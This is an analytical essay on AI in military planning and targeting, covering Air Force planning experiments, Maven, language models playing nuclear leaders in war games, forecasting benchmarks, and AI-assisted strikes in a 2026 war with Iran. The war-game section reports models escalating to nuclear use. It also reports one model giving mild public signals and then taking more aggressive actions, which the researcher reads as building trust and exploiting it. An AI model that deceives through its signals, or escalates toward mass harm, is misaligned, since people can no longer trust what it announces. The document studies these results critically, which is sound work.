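The program discards the plan in which the aircraft run out of fuel and ranks the others. If the only tanker is busy until noon and the commander wants the strike by ten, it also rules out the detours, which need refueling, and the direct flight with jamming becomes the best choice. A person can compare five plans by hand, but ten routes, eight departure times, five mixes of supporting aircraft and six loads of weapons make 2,400 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

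### Thousands of plans in an hour

The US Air Force tests planning tools in short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and one military team watched crews plan without software. The seven teams then had two weeks to build tools for the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon to destroy a given target. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools.

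Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force programme behind the experiment, told reporters that some of the plans would not work. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. The software's mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

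Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. But the same error rate produces far more bad plans when a program writes thousands of them. Only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and at that rate 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones.

A crew could stop checking once it found a sound plan. If an expert needs three minutes to check a plan and 70% of the plans are sound, she will find a sound one in a little over four minutes on average, still far less than 16. But she has to recognise the bad ones, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Ranking the plans can make this harder, because a program that ignores cloud will overrate plans that need a clear view of the target and may put flawed plans at the top of the list.

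Such errors may be easy to fix once somebody finds them. According to the Department of War, changing one algorithm would have raised the figure from 70% to more than 90%.

### The 97% result

In September 2025, DASH 3 gave American, British and Canadian personnel a wider range of problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for plans people wrote.

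*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that "viable" essentially meant that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Henley does not say who rated the plans, or whether the raters knew which ones a machine had written. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers themselves announced effects such as closed airfields.

The 97% score also comes from a single company's tool. Before the test, its developers had standardised all the data, reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools, so its figures compare the best tool with typical human performance.

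The people also had several disadvantages. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. They had to read about 20 pages of background and use unclassified substitutes for their usual systems. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, which some of the problems involved.

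The result is still meaningful under these conditions, because war also gives tired people unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and the participants forgot details that the computer retained. The gap between 48% and 97% might shrink in a fairer comparison, but it is large enough that the computer would probably still do better. The advance preparation is a more serious limitation, because in a war somebody would have to keep cleaning the data while units were losing equipment and sending in contradictory reports.

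The value of the extra speed depends on how urgent the plan is. If a strike involves a two-hour flight, planning it in one minute instead of 19 cuts the total time by only 13%. But if aircraft are already in the air when a missile damages their home base, those 18 minutes could determine whether they land safely. Drafting courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that units can carry out. If every step took equally long, eliminating this one would save less than 8% of the time.

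Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. But they were prototypes from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

### Helping a whole staff

The US Army's staff college tried AI on mission analysis, which involves more reading and writing than choosing weapons. According to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students took about five hours to do the work the usual way. Two others built a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and finished in two hours. The pair therefore used about 4 hours of human labour, compared with 70 for the larger group. One agent listed tasks, constraints and risks, another studied the terrain and enemy, and a third combined their work into a draft mission statement and criteria for judging plans.

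The AI team's briefing scored 60% when graded against the human staff's, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. A perfect score meant an exact match with the human work, so the scale measured resemblance more than quality. The agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students but could not gain points for this. They left out risk assessments because of gaps in their instructions. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

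The Pentagon's Thunderforge project is much more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build the system for American headquarters in the Pacific and Europe. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that it will automate staff work, help draft plans and run AI war games to compare them. AI agents will also look for weaknesses that human planners have missed, according to the IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

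The most impressive figure for Thunderforge comes from marketing for a Scale AI eBook, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). According to the summary, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better quality. It attributes the result to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The test report does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot see how many teams took part or who judged their work.

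Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* overstates the result by promising to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. That figure applies to mission analysis, which is only the first step of planning. If that step takes a third of the total time, finishing it 36% faster saves 12% of the total.

In its policy paper *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI complains that experiments have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide what the military teaches and buys. It wants staffs with and without AI tools to be compared in every major war game that uses AI. As a vendor, Scale AI would benefit from more experiments, but its complaint is reasonable.

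### From experiments to headquarters

The Pentagon has started introducing these tools without waiting for that evidence. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises rigorous testing during development and use, but includes no test results. It also says that the software does not select or strike targets by itself.

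That leaves the final decision to a person, but the software still has a lot of influence, because a commander who receives three options in a few seconds may never learn what the agents left out. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

Agent Network builds on command software from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven's users can compare ways to strike a target by time, distance and fuel. NATO declared its own version fully operational in August 2026. About 550 people have used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). NATO therefore has considerable experience of running a headquarters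 with the system, but the number of users doesn't show whether those headquarters made better decisions. NATO planners have also evaluated Onebrief, another planning tool, on unclassified scenarios, according to the NATO Innovation Hub.

### An enemy who can react

Neither the Air Force nor the reporters who covered DASH 2 and DASH 3 mention a live opponent who could respond to the plans. An opponent matters because a plan can satisfy every constraint and still fail. In the bomber example, suppose the enemy expects the detour and moves a launcher from the direct route to cover it. With jamming, the bomber now has an 81% chance of reaching the target by the detour and a 90% chance by the direct route. Both plans are still feasible, so a judge who checked only fuel and forces would approve either, but the program has recommended the detour, which is now the worse plan.

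A program that always picks the same route in the same circumstances is also predictable. As with the two mountain passes, the bomber's commander may do better to choose between routes at random, with the right probabilities. The software could calculate those probabilities only if its designers treated the enemy as another player rather than a fixed set of dangers.

The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026. DefenseScoop reported that it combined several AI tools in one session in May, and the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes another session in July.

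Thunderforge has come closer to being tested against an opponent. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes plans to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The Pacific command tried some of the software's functions in a tabletop exercise that June. The command does not appear to have published any evidence of whether staffs did better against the enemy with Thunderforge than without it.

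Thunderforge will also compare plans in simulations, so it may favour ones that win only because of a flaw in the simulator, as could happen in RAND's small combat model.

A better test would give two staffs the same mission against the same human opponents, provide AI to only one staff, and repeat the exercise many times. The opponents would also need time to study the software, because KataGo seemed almost unbeatable until somebody trained an adversary against it. Scale AI's paper similarly recommends "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make the tools fail.

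### Smaller staffs

If two people with software can do the work of 14, armies could use much smaller headquarters. Richards and Arrington argue that small staffs could spread out more easily and would give off fewer radio signals that help an enemy find them. But a headquarters needs spare people so that it can keep working when it loses its network or a senior officer. Richards and Arrington would therefore mainly cut staff who produce information, and keep most of those who coordinate it and answer for decisions. They want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first.

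How much an army gains from spreading out depends on whether it has spare headquarters. Suppose an enemy has a 30% chance of destroying a large headquarters and a 10% chance of destroying a small one. Switching from one large headquarters to one small one cuts the risk of losing command from 30% to 10%. Having three small ones, each able to take over from the others, cuts it to 0.1% if the enemy has to find each separately. The Army college's 14 students could have formed seven two-person teams, so an army might gain more from AI by creating spare headquarters than by employing fewer officers.

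Even seven teams would offer less protection if they all relied on the same software. Jamming or a cyberattack could disable them all at once. They might also all accept the same bad plan. Separate human staffs are more likely to make different mistakes and notice one another's.

A 2025 study in The Republic of Agora is more favourable to small staffs. It compared three conceptual designs for AI-assisted staffs, rather than working headquarters, in scenarios of a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. An adaptive design scored highest and coped best with Chinese attempts to disrupt it, and smaller staffs generally produced more workable options faster than large traditional ones. These conclusions depend on officers being able to check the software's recommendations and take over when networks fail.

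Those officers would need regular practice at planning without AI. Small Wars Journal acknowledges that junior officers could lose skills by handing their analysis to a machine, and that staffs may accept its polished work too readily. In DASH 3, participants came to trust the tools more as they used them, which helps only if they can still spot the errors. Hochfellner's *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (2026) recommends planning exercises with compulsory pauses for officers to examine the AI's reasoning and their own. Such exercises would take up some of the time that AI saves, but they could be held before a war, when speed matters less.

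## Language models as national leaders in simulated crises

Planning software can work out how to strike a target, but somebody still has to decide whether the strike would serve any purpose. Researchers have started testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on such decisions by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, run imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally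 chose violent or nuclear escalation.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports that the models were much more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the scenario's wording. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

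Payne, who teaches at King's College London, ran a more detailed test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks.

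On each of the 329 turns, both models first considered the situation and whether the opponent was credible, then forecast the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both models acted at the same time.

The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to the nuclear destruction of cities. Payne scored each action between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. The side whose action scored higher gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear actions, even signals, carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that raised the action by up to three steps. Only the model that had the accident knew about it.

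Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side that was ahead won. Half of these games ended well before the deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
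| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when it had no deadline, even as it slowly lost ground, but it could escalate sharply as a deadline approached. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won by using a tactical nuclear weapon.

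This reversal appeared in very few games, and the deadlines may not fully explain it. The scenarios with deadlines also tended to describe greater dangers. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

### Forecasts and deception

Payne compared each model's forecasts with what its opponent did, and its signals with what it did itself.

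| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions more aggressive than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |

Two-thirds of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action. That is a wide margin, since limited border raids score 50 and all-out conventional war scores 100.

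Some of the worst errors came at decisive moments. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was nearly four points ahead and judged that GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve, because GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through. Claude expected a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, an action that scored so much higher than Claude's that GPT-5.2 won the game immediately. In two other games, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 abandoned that restraint.

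Claude mostly signaled its mild actions honestly, but 60 to 70% of its stronger actions went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern is automatic, though, because when an action is near the top of the scale, there is little room for a signal above it.

It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. According to one of Payne's appendices, a model received its opponent's signal only after both had acted, when any lie was already obvious, but another passage implies that the signal arrived earlier. If the appendix is right, signals could build a reputation but could not mislead an opponent on the same turn.

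### How the games turned nuclear

In 95% of games, at least one model chose an action that scored at least as high as a limited nuclear strike. That count seems to include threats against cities, which score higher than a limited strike, so actual nuclear use may have been somewhat rarer.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that favoured striking first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended.

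The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. Using nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. Payne found 28 cases in which a model acted at or above the level of a limited strike and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated after only four.

### Why winning is weak evidence of judgment

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. A model that backs down while its opponent does not will lose territory, even if it has good reasons. In one game between two copies of Claude, the side that was almost four points behind won outright by jumping to a threat against cities while the other made a lesser nuclear threat. Most governments would rather lose a disputed border region than win it in a nuclear war, but a model with that preference would lose Payne's game because the score does not include deaths.

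All three models played under the same rules but behaved differently, so the scoring cannot fully explain their behavior. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how models differ than of how well any of them judges a crisis. It also gives a reason to test a model with a cautious record under other conditions, such as a deadline, before trusting it.

Claude's wins came against other language models, which had probably learned from many of the same books on deterrence. As with self-play programs, success against similar opponents is weak evidence of how a model would fare against people who had studied it. Payne thinks simulations like his could help researchers explore crises if they first check the models against known patterns of human behaviour. He does not suggest putting language models in charge of nuclear weapons.

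A simulated crisis has no real outcome to show which moves were wise. Replaying historical crises would not fully solve this, because a model's training data usually includes how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore what it has learned about an outcome does not reliably keep that information out of its reasoning. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 136 engagements from real wars, removed the names and discarded any that models seemed able to identify. They still graded the tactical advice against their own scoring guide, because nobody can rerun a battle to test the advice.

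### The same question asked again

A larger study in August 2026 avoided the scoring problem by not scoring the answers. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied the country that needed advice and gave every version to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

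All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness. Less randomness would probably have made the answers more consistent, but it would not have made the advice sounder. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear attack most often.

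The models recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different forces and doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues also describe a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a prompt about a military crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

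Every model in the benchmark recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of escalation answers, while 95% of Payne's games included at least one nuclear strike. The two results are closer than they look, because each game gave the players many chances to strike. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and if each player had a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike on every turn, nearly half of such games would include one. Payne's figure is still much higher, probably because his scoring rewarded escalation and his crises could worsen from one turn to the next.

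The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether experts would have agreed with one another any more often than the models did. Its fixed options also left out some sensible advice. When Jensen and colleagues allowed the models to reject all the options on a sample of questions, they did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

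### When an AI is the umpire

If an AI also decides what each move achieves, that adds another source of error. Rivera and colleagues used a model this way, and planning systems such as Thunderforge may do something similar when they run war games.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested AI umpires on 378 moves from nine games about a cyberattack. For each move, the umpire set a target number and a 20-sided die decided whether the move succeeded. Epstein kept the same die rolls and changed only the umpire. When the AI could adjust a number from a rulebook, rerunning it changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes. When it could choose any number, rerunning it changed 14 to 16%.

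These changes can be hard to notice. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein's test measured only consistency, so a rulebook that was always wrong could pass it.

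### Forecasts that events can check

Forecasting tournaments test one part of strategic judgment better, because each question eventually has an answer. ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. Its basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to something that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

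The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave the best model of October 2025 a score of 0.102, compared with 0.117 for one released a year earlier (lower is better). Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, and the institute expected models to catch up in about November 2026. They seem to have done so early, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

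Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", such as where a share price will be on a given date. These suit machines, which can quickly look up past figures. The other half comes from "market questions" taken from forecasting websites, which include one-off political events and are closer to what a government needs to know. In April, superforecasters had a large lead on these, with a Brier score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

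Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, under time pressure and without working in teams, and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Scores are available only for questions that have resolved, most of which covered short periods. Some models also copied the market's probability when the question included it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they were given, although the superforecasters hadn't either.

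In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, professionals and AI programs answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score of a team of the best programs against a team of ten professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
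|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments was small enough to be luck. They did better as individuals, and took the top four places in the summer. The spring comparison used 99 questions, which all resolved within about five months. Metaculus found that the programs did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though there were too few of each to be sure. The questions covered geopolitics and other subjects, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and Metaculus does not score geopolitics separately.

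In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, recalls writing a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, when AI programs held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, he thought they were close.

### Rare events and enemies who react

These results weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that people will keep the advantage in strategy, at least for the part that consists of prediction. In little more than a year, machines have gone from clearly worse than the best human forecasters to about as good. They are also cheap and fast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while a cabinet could put hundreds of questions to an AI in an afternoon.

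But the most important questions in strategy are usually conditional, such as whether the United States would negotiate if Japan attacked its fleet. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things nobody has yet shown AI can do well. They are hard to score because a government that decides not to attack never learns what an attack would have led to.

Wars between nuclear powers are also too rare for forecasters to learn much from them, whereas Tesla reports its deliveries every three months. Suppose one program puts the yearly chance of a nuclear attack at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The chance of twenty years without an attack would be 82% if the first were right and 36% if the second were, so such a period would favour the first estimate by only a little over two to one.

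People also have few past crises to learn from, and in the war scare of 1983 Soviet and American officials misread each other. So a model that forecasts ordinary politics as well as the best humans might do better than a cabinet in a crisis. But forecasters in a crisis must also update quickly, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a study in which models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived.

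An enemy can also try to make a forecast wrong, which Tesla has no reason to do. If a government's decisions depended on a commercial model, a rival could buy access to the same model, describe the crisis from the government's side, and look for a move the model did not predict. Because the answers vary from run to run, the rival could ask thousands of times to learn how often each one came up.

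## AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting system that included Anthropic's language model Claude, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was probably the largest wartime test yet of AI in military decisions, but the war still had no settlement nine months later.

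### How Maven proposes a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It has since become a shared map on which staff can find a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. It can combine satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. CSIS reports that in 2024 it drew on 179 data sources for Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East.

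Image-recognition software picks out an object, such as a possible missile launcher, and draws a yellow box around it on the screen. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. If a user then selects the object as a target, another algorithm proposes a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares the options, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

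Much of the time saved comes from collecting data automatically. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering information and 3% analysing it. If software cuts the gathering by nine-tenths, a job that took 100 hours takes 12.7, including the same three hours of analysis. A staff could therefore work almost eight times as fast without taking less care.

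In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war, but CSIS gives no error rates for either group. A commander who receives targets eight times as fast may also start to shorten those three hours.

Claude's contribution is harder to establish, because the accounts cited here do not clearly separate it from that of Maven's other software. A former Maven official told an interviewer that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. The Decoder, summarising reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, says the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance. *Claude AI Helped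 Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command also used Claude to simulate battles.

Military staffs used language models heavily. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, peak daily use rose about 45-fold during the air war and at one point reached 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that these models read and write. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the models had produced.

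Hours before the first strikes, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Agencies had six months to stop, so the military kept using it. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the administration later acknowledged in a court case that it had also used Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, for strikes on Iran.

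### How much human approval meant

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions" about what to shoot. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, doubts that they had time to make those decisions properly. He calculates that at the opening weeks' average of around 500 targets a day, each target would get just under three minutes.

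That calculation assumes the whole military considered one target at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and staff had prepared many targets before the war. The true time per target is probably well above three minutes, but nobody outside the military knows how long reviewers spent on a typical target or how often they rejected one.

More time would also not help much if reviewers trusted the software. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) warns that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them. The Pentagon requires its staff to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to learn where each one fails. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point about human approval (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster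 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### From the first strikes to December

The opening American and Israeli strikes on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that the strikes hit far more targets on the first day than in the 1991 Gulf War, when aircraft struck just over 150 in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. The Pentagon gives the same figure for all 38 days of the air war, or about 340 targets a day.

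Maven could apparently have supplied many more targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book's claim that Maven has raised the possible pace to 5,000 targets a day. If that is right, the main limits on the campaign were aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting, and a faster Maven would have made little difference.

The two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war. Turse (2026), in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, pointed out that the memorandum left the Strait of Hormuz open and Iran without a nuclear agreement, much as before the war. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and a large share of the world's oil passes through it.

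The truce did not hold, and in July American forces bombed Iranian forces around the strait for two weeks, until Cooper recommended stopping. O'Connor writes that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Cooper was referring only to targets for the Hormuz campaign, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which summarises the original Axios report. A shortage of interceptors (missiles that shoot down other missiles) and talks led by Oman also influenced Trump's decision to pause the strikes.

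The two sides were exchanging attacks again by early September. *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reports that Trump's aides wanted to avoid escalation before the November elections, so by then politics also limited the pace of the war. Trump's party lost those elections, and he has acknowledged that the war probably contributed.

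In late November, O'Connor said the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded and Iran was still striking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass. Iran attacked Bahrain on 21 November, according to ABC News' *Tehran says Strait of Hormuz will be safe* (2026). On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, and more tankers came under attack.

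The American military's account of the shipping is less bleak. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports the military's claim that it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil. That much oil is more than three months of normal traffic before the war. If the figure is right, the strait is dangerous and expensive to use but far from closed.

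### What speed was worth

The clearest benefit of AI in the war was defensive. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports his estimate that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in three seconds but 100 miles in 20 minutes, so a warning delayed by 20 minutes may arrive after the aircraft has passed the missile launcher.

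Outsiders cannot check how many aircraft this saved, but machines should do well at this sort of task because everyone agrees that the aim is to keep the crew alive, and an unnecessary warning usually leads only to a detour.

Faster targeting also helped the attackers early on. Schmitt judges that the opening strikes came faster than Iran could understand and respond to them. But he points out that the shock wears off, because no air force can keep up such a pace for long. In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A computer could do that calculation well, and the result would help commanders decide how fast to strike.

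Iran also had some help from AI. MizarVision, a satellite-imagery company in Shanghai, published photographs in which AI had labelled American aircraft and air defences. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a report that Iran later attacked a number of the places shown. The labelled photographs were much cruder than Maven, but they were free and could still help with targeting large bases, which cannot move.

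### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Early reports based on Iranian state media put it at 175 or more. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American officials told the New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

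The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on an American target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The intelligence was reportedly out of date. Arquilla says it predated the school's opening a decade ago and that nobody checked it against recent satellite images.

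AI's role is much less certain. O'Connor cites media reports that blame the strike on ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, and Arquilla calls the strike a failure of both people and machines. No public evidence so far shows whether Maven suggested the school as a target, passed on an old database entry, or made no difference.

The strike came in the first few hours of the war, so planners had probably chosen the target in advance and could have looked at a new photograph. This makes it less convincing to blame the Air Force's obsession with speed, as Arquilla does. Speed may still have contributed if planners were preparing so many targets that nobody had time to re-examine the old ones.

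American forces made mistakes of this kind before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI could speed up this type of error if it simply copied existing procedures. If one in every 1,000 entries in a target database is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets will probably make no mistakes, but one that strikes 13,000 should expect to make 13.

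AI tools also helped assess the results of strikes, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Defense One (2026), but checking the damage may not reveal that a target was mislabelled. If the database lists a school as a military building, a photograph of the ruins will confirm that the strike succeeded, so someone has to check the label separately. Software could help by comparing old entries with recent images and flagging buildings whose use seems to have changed, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians.

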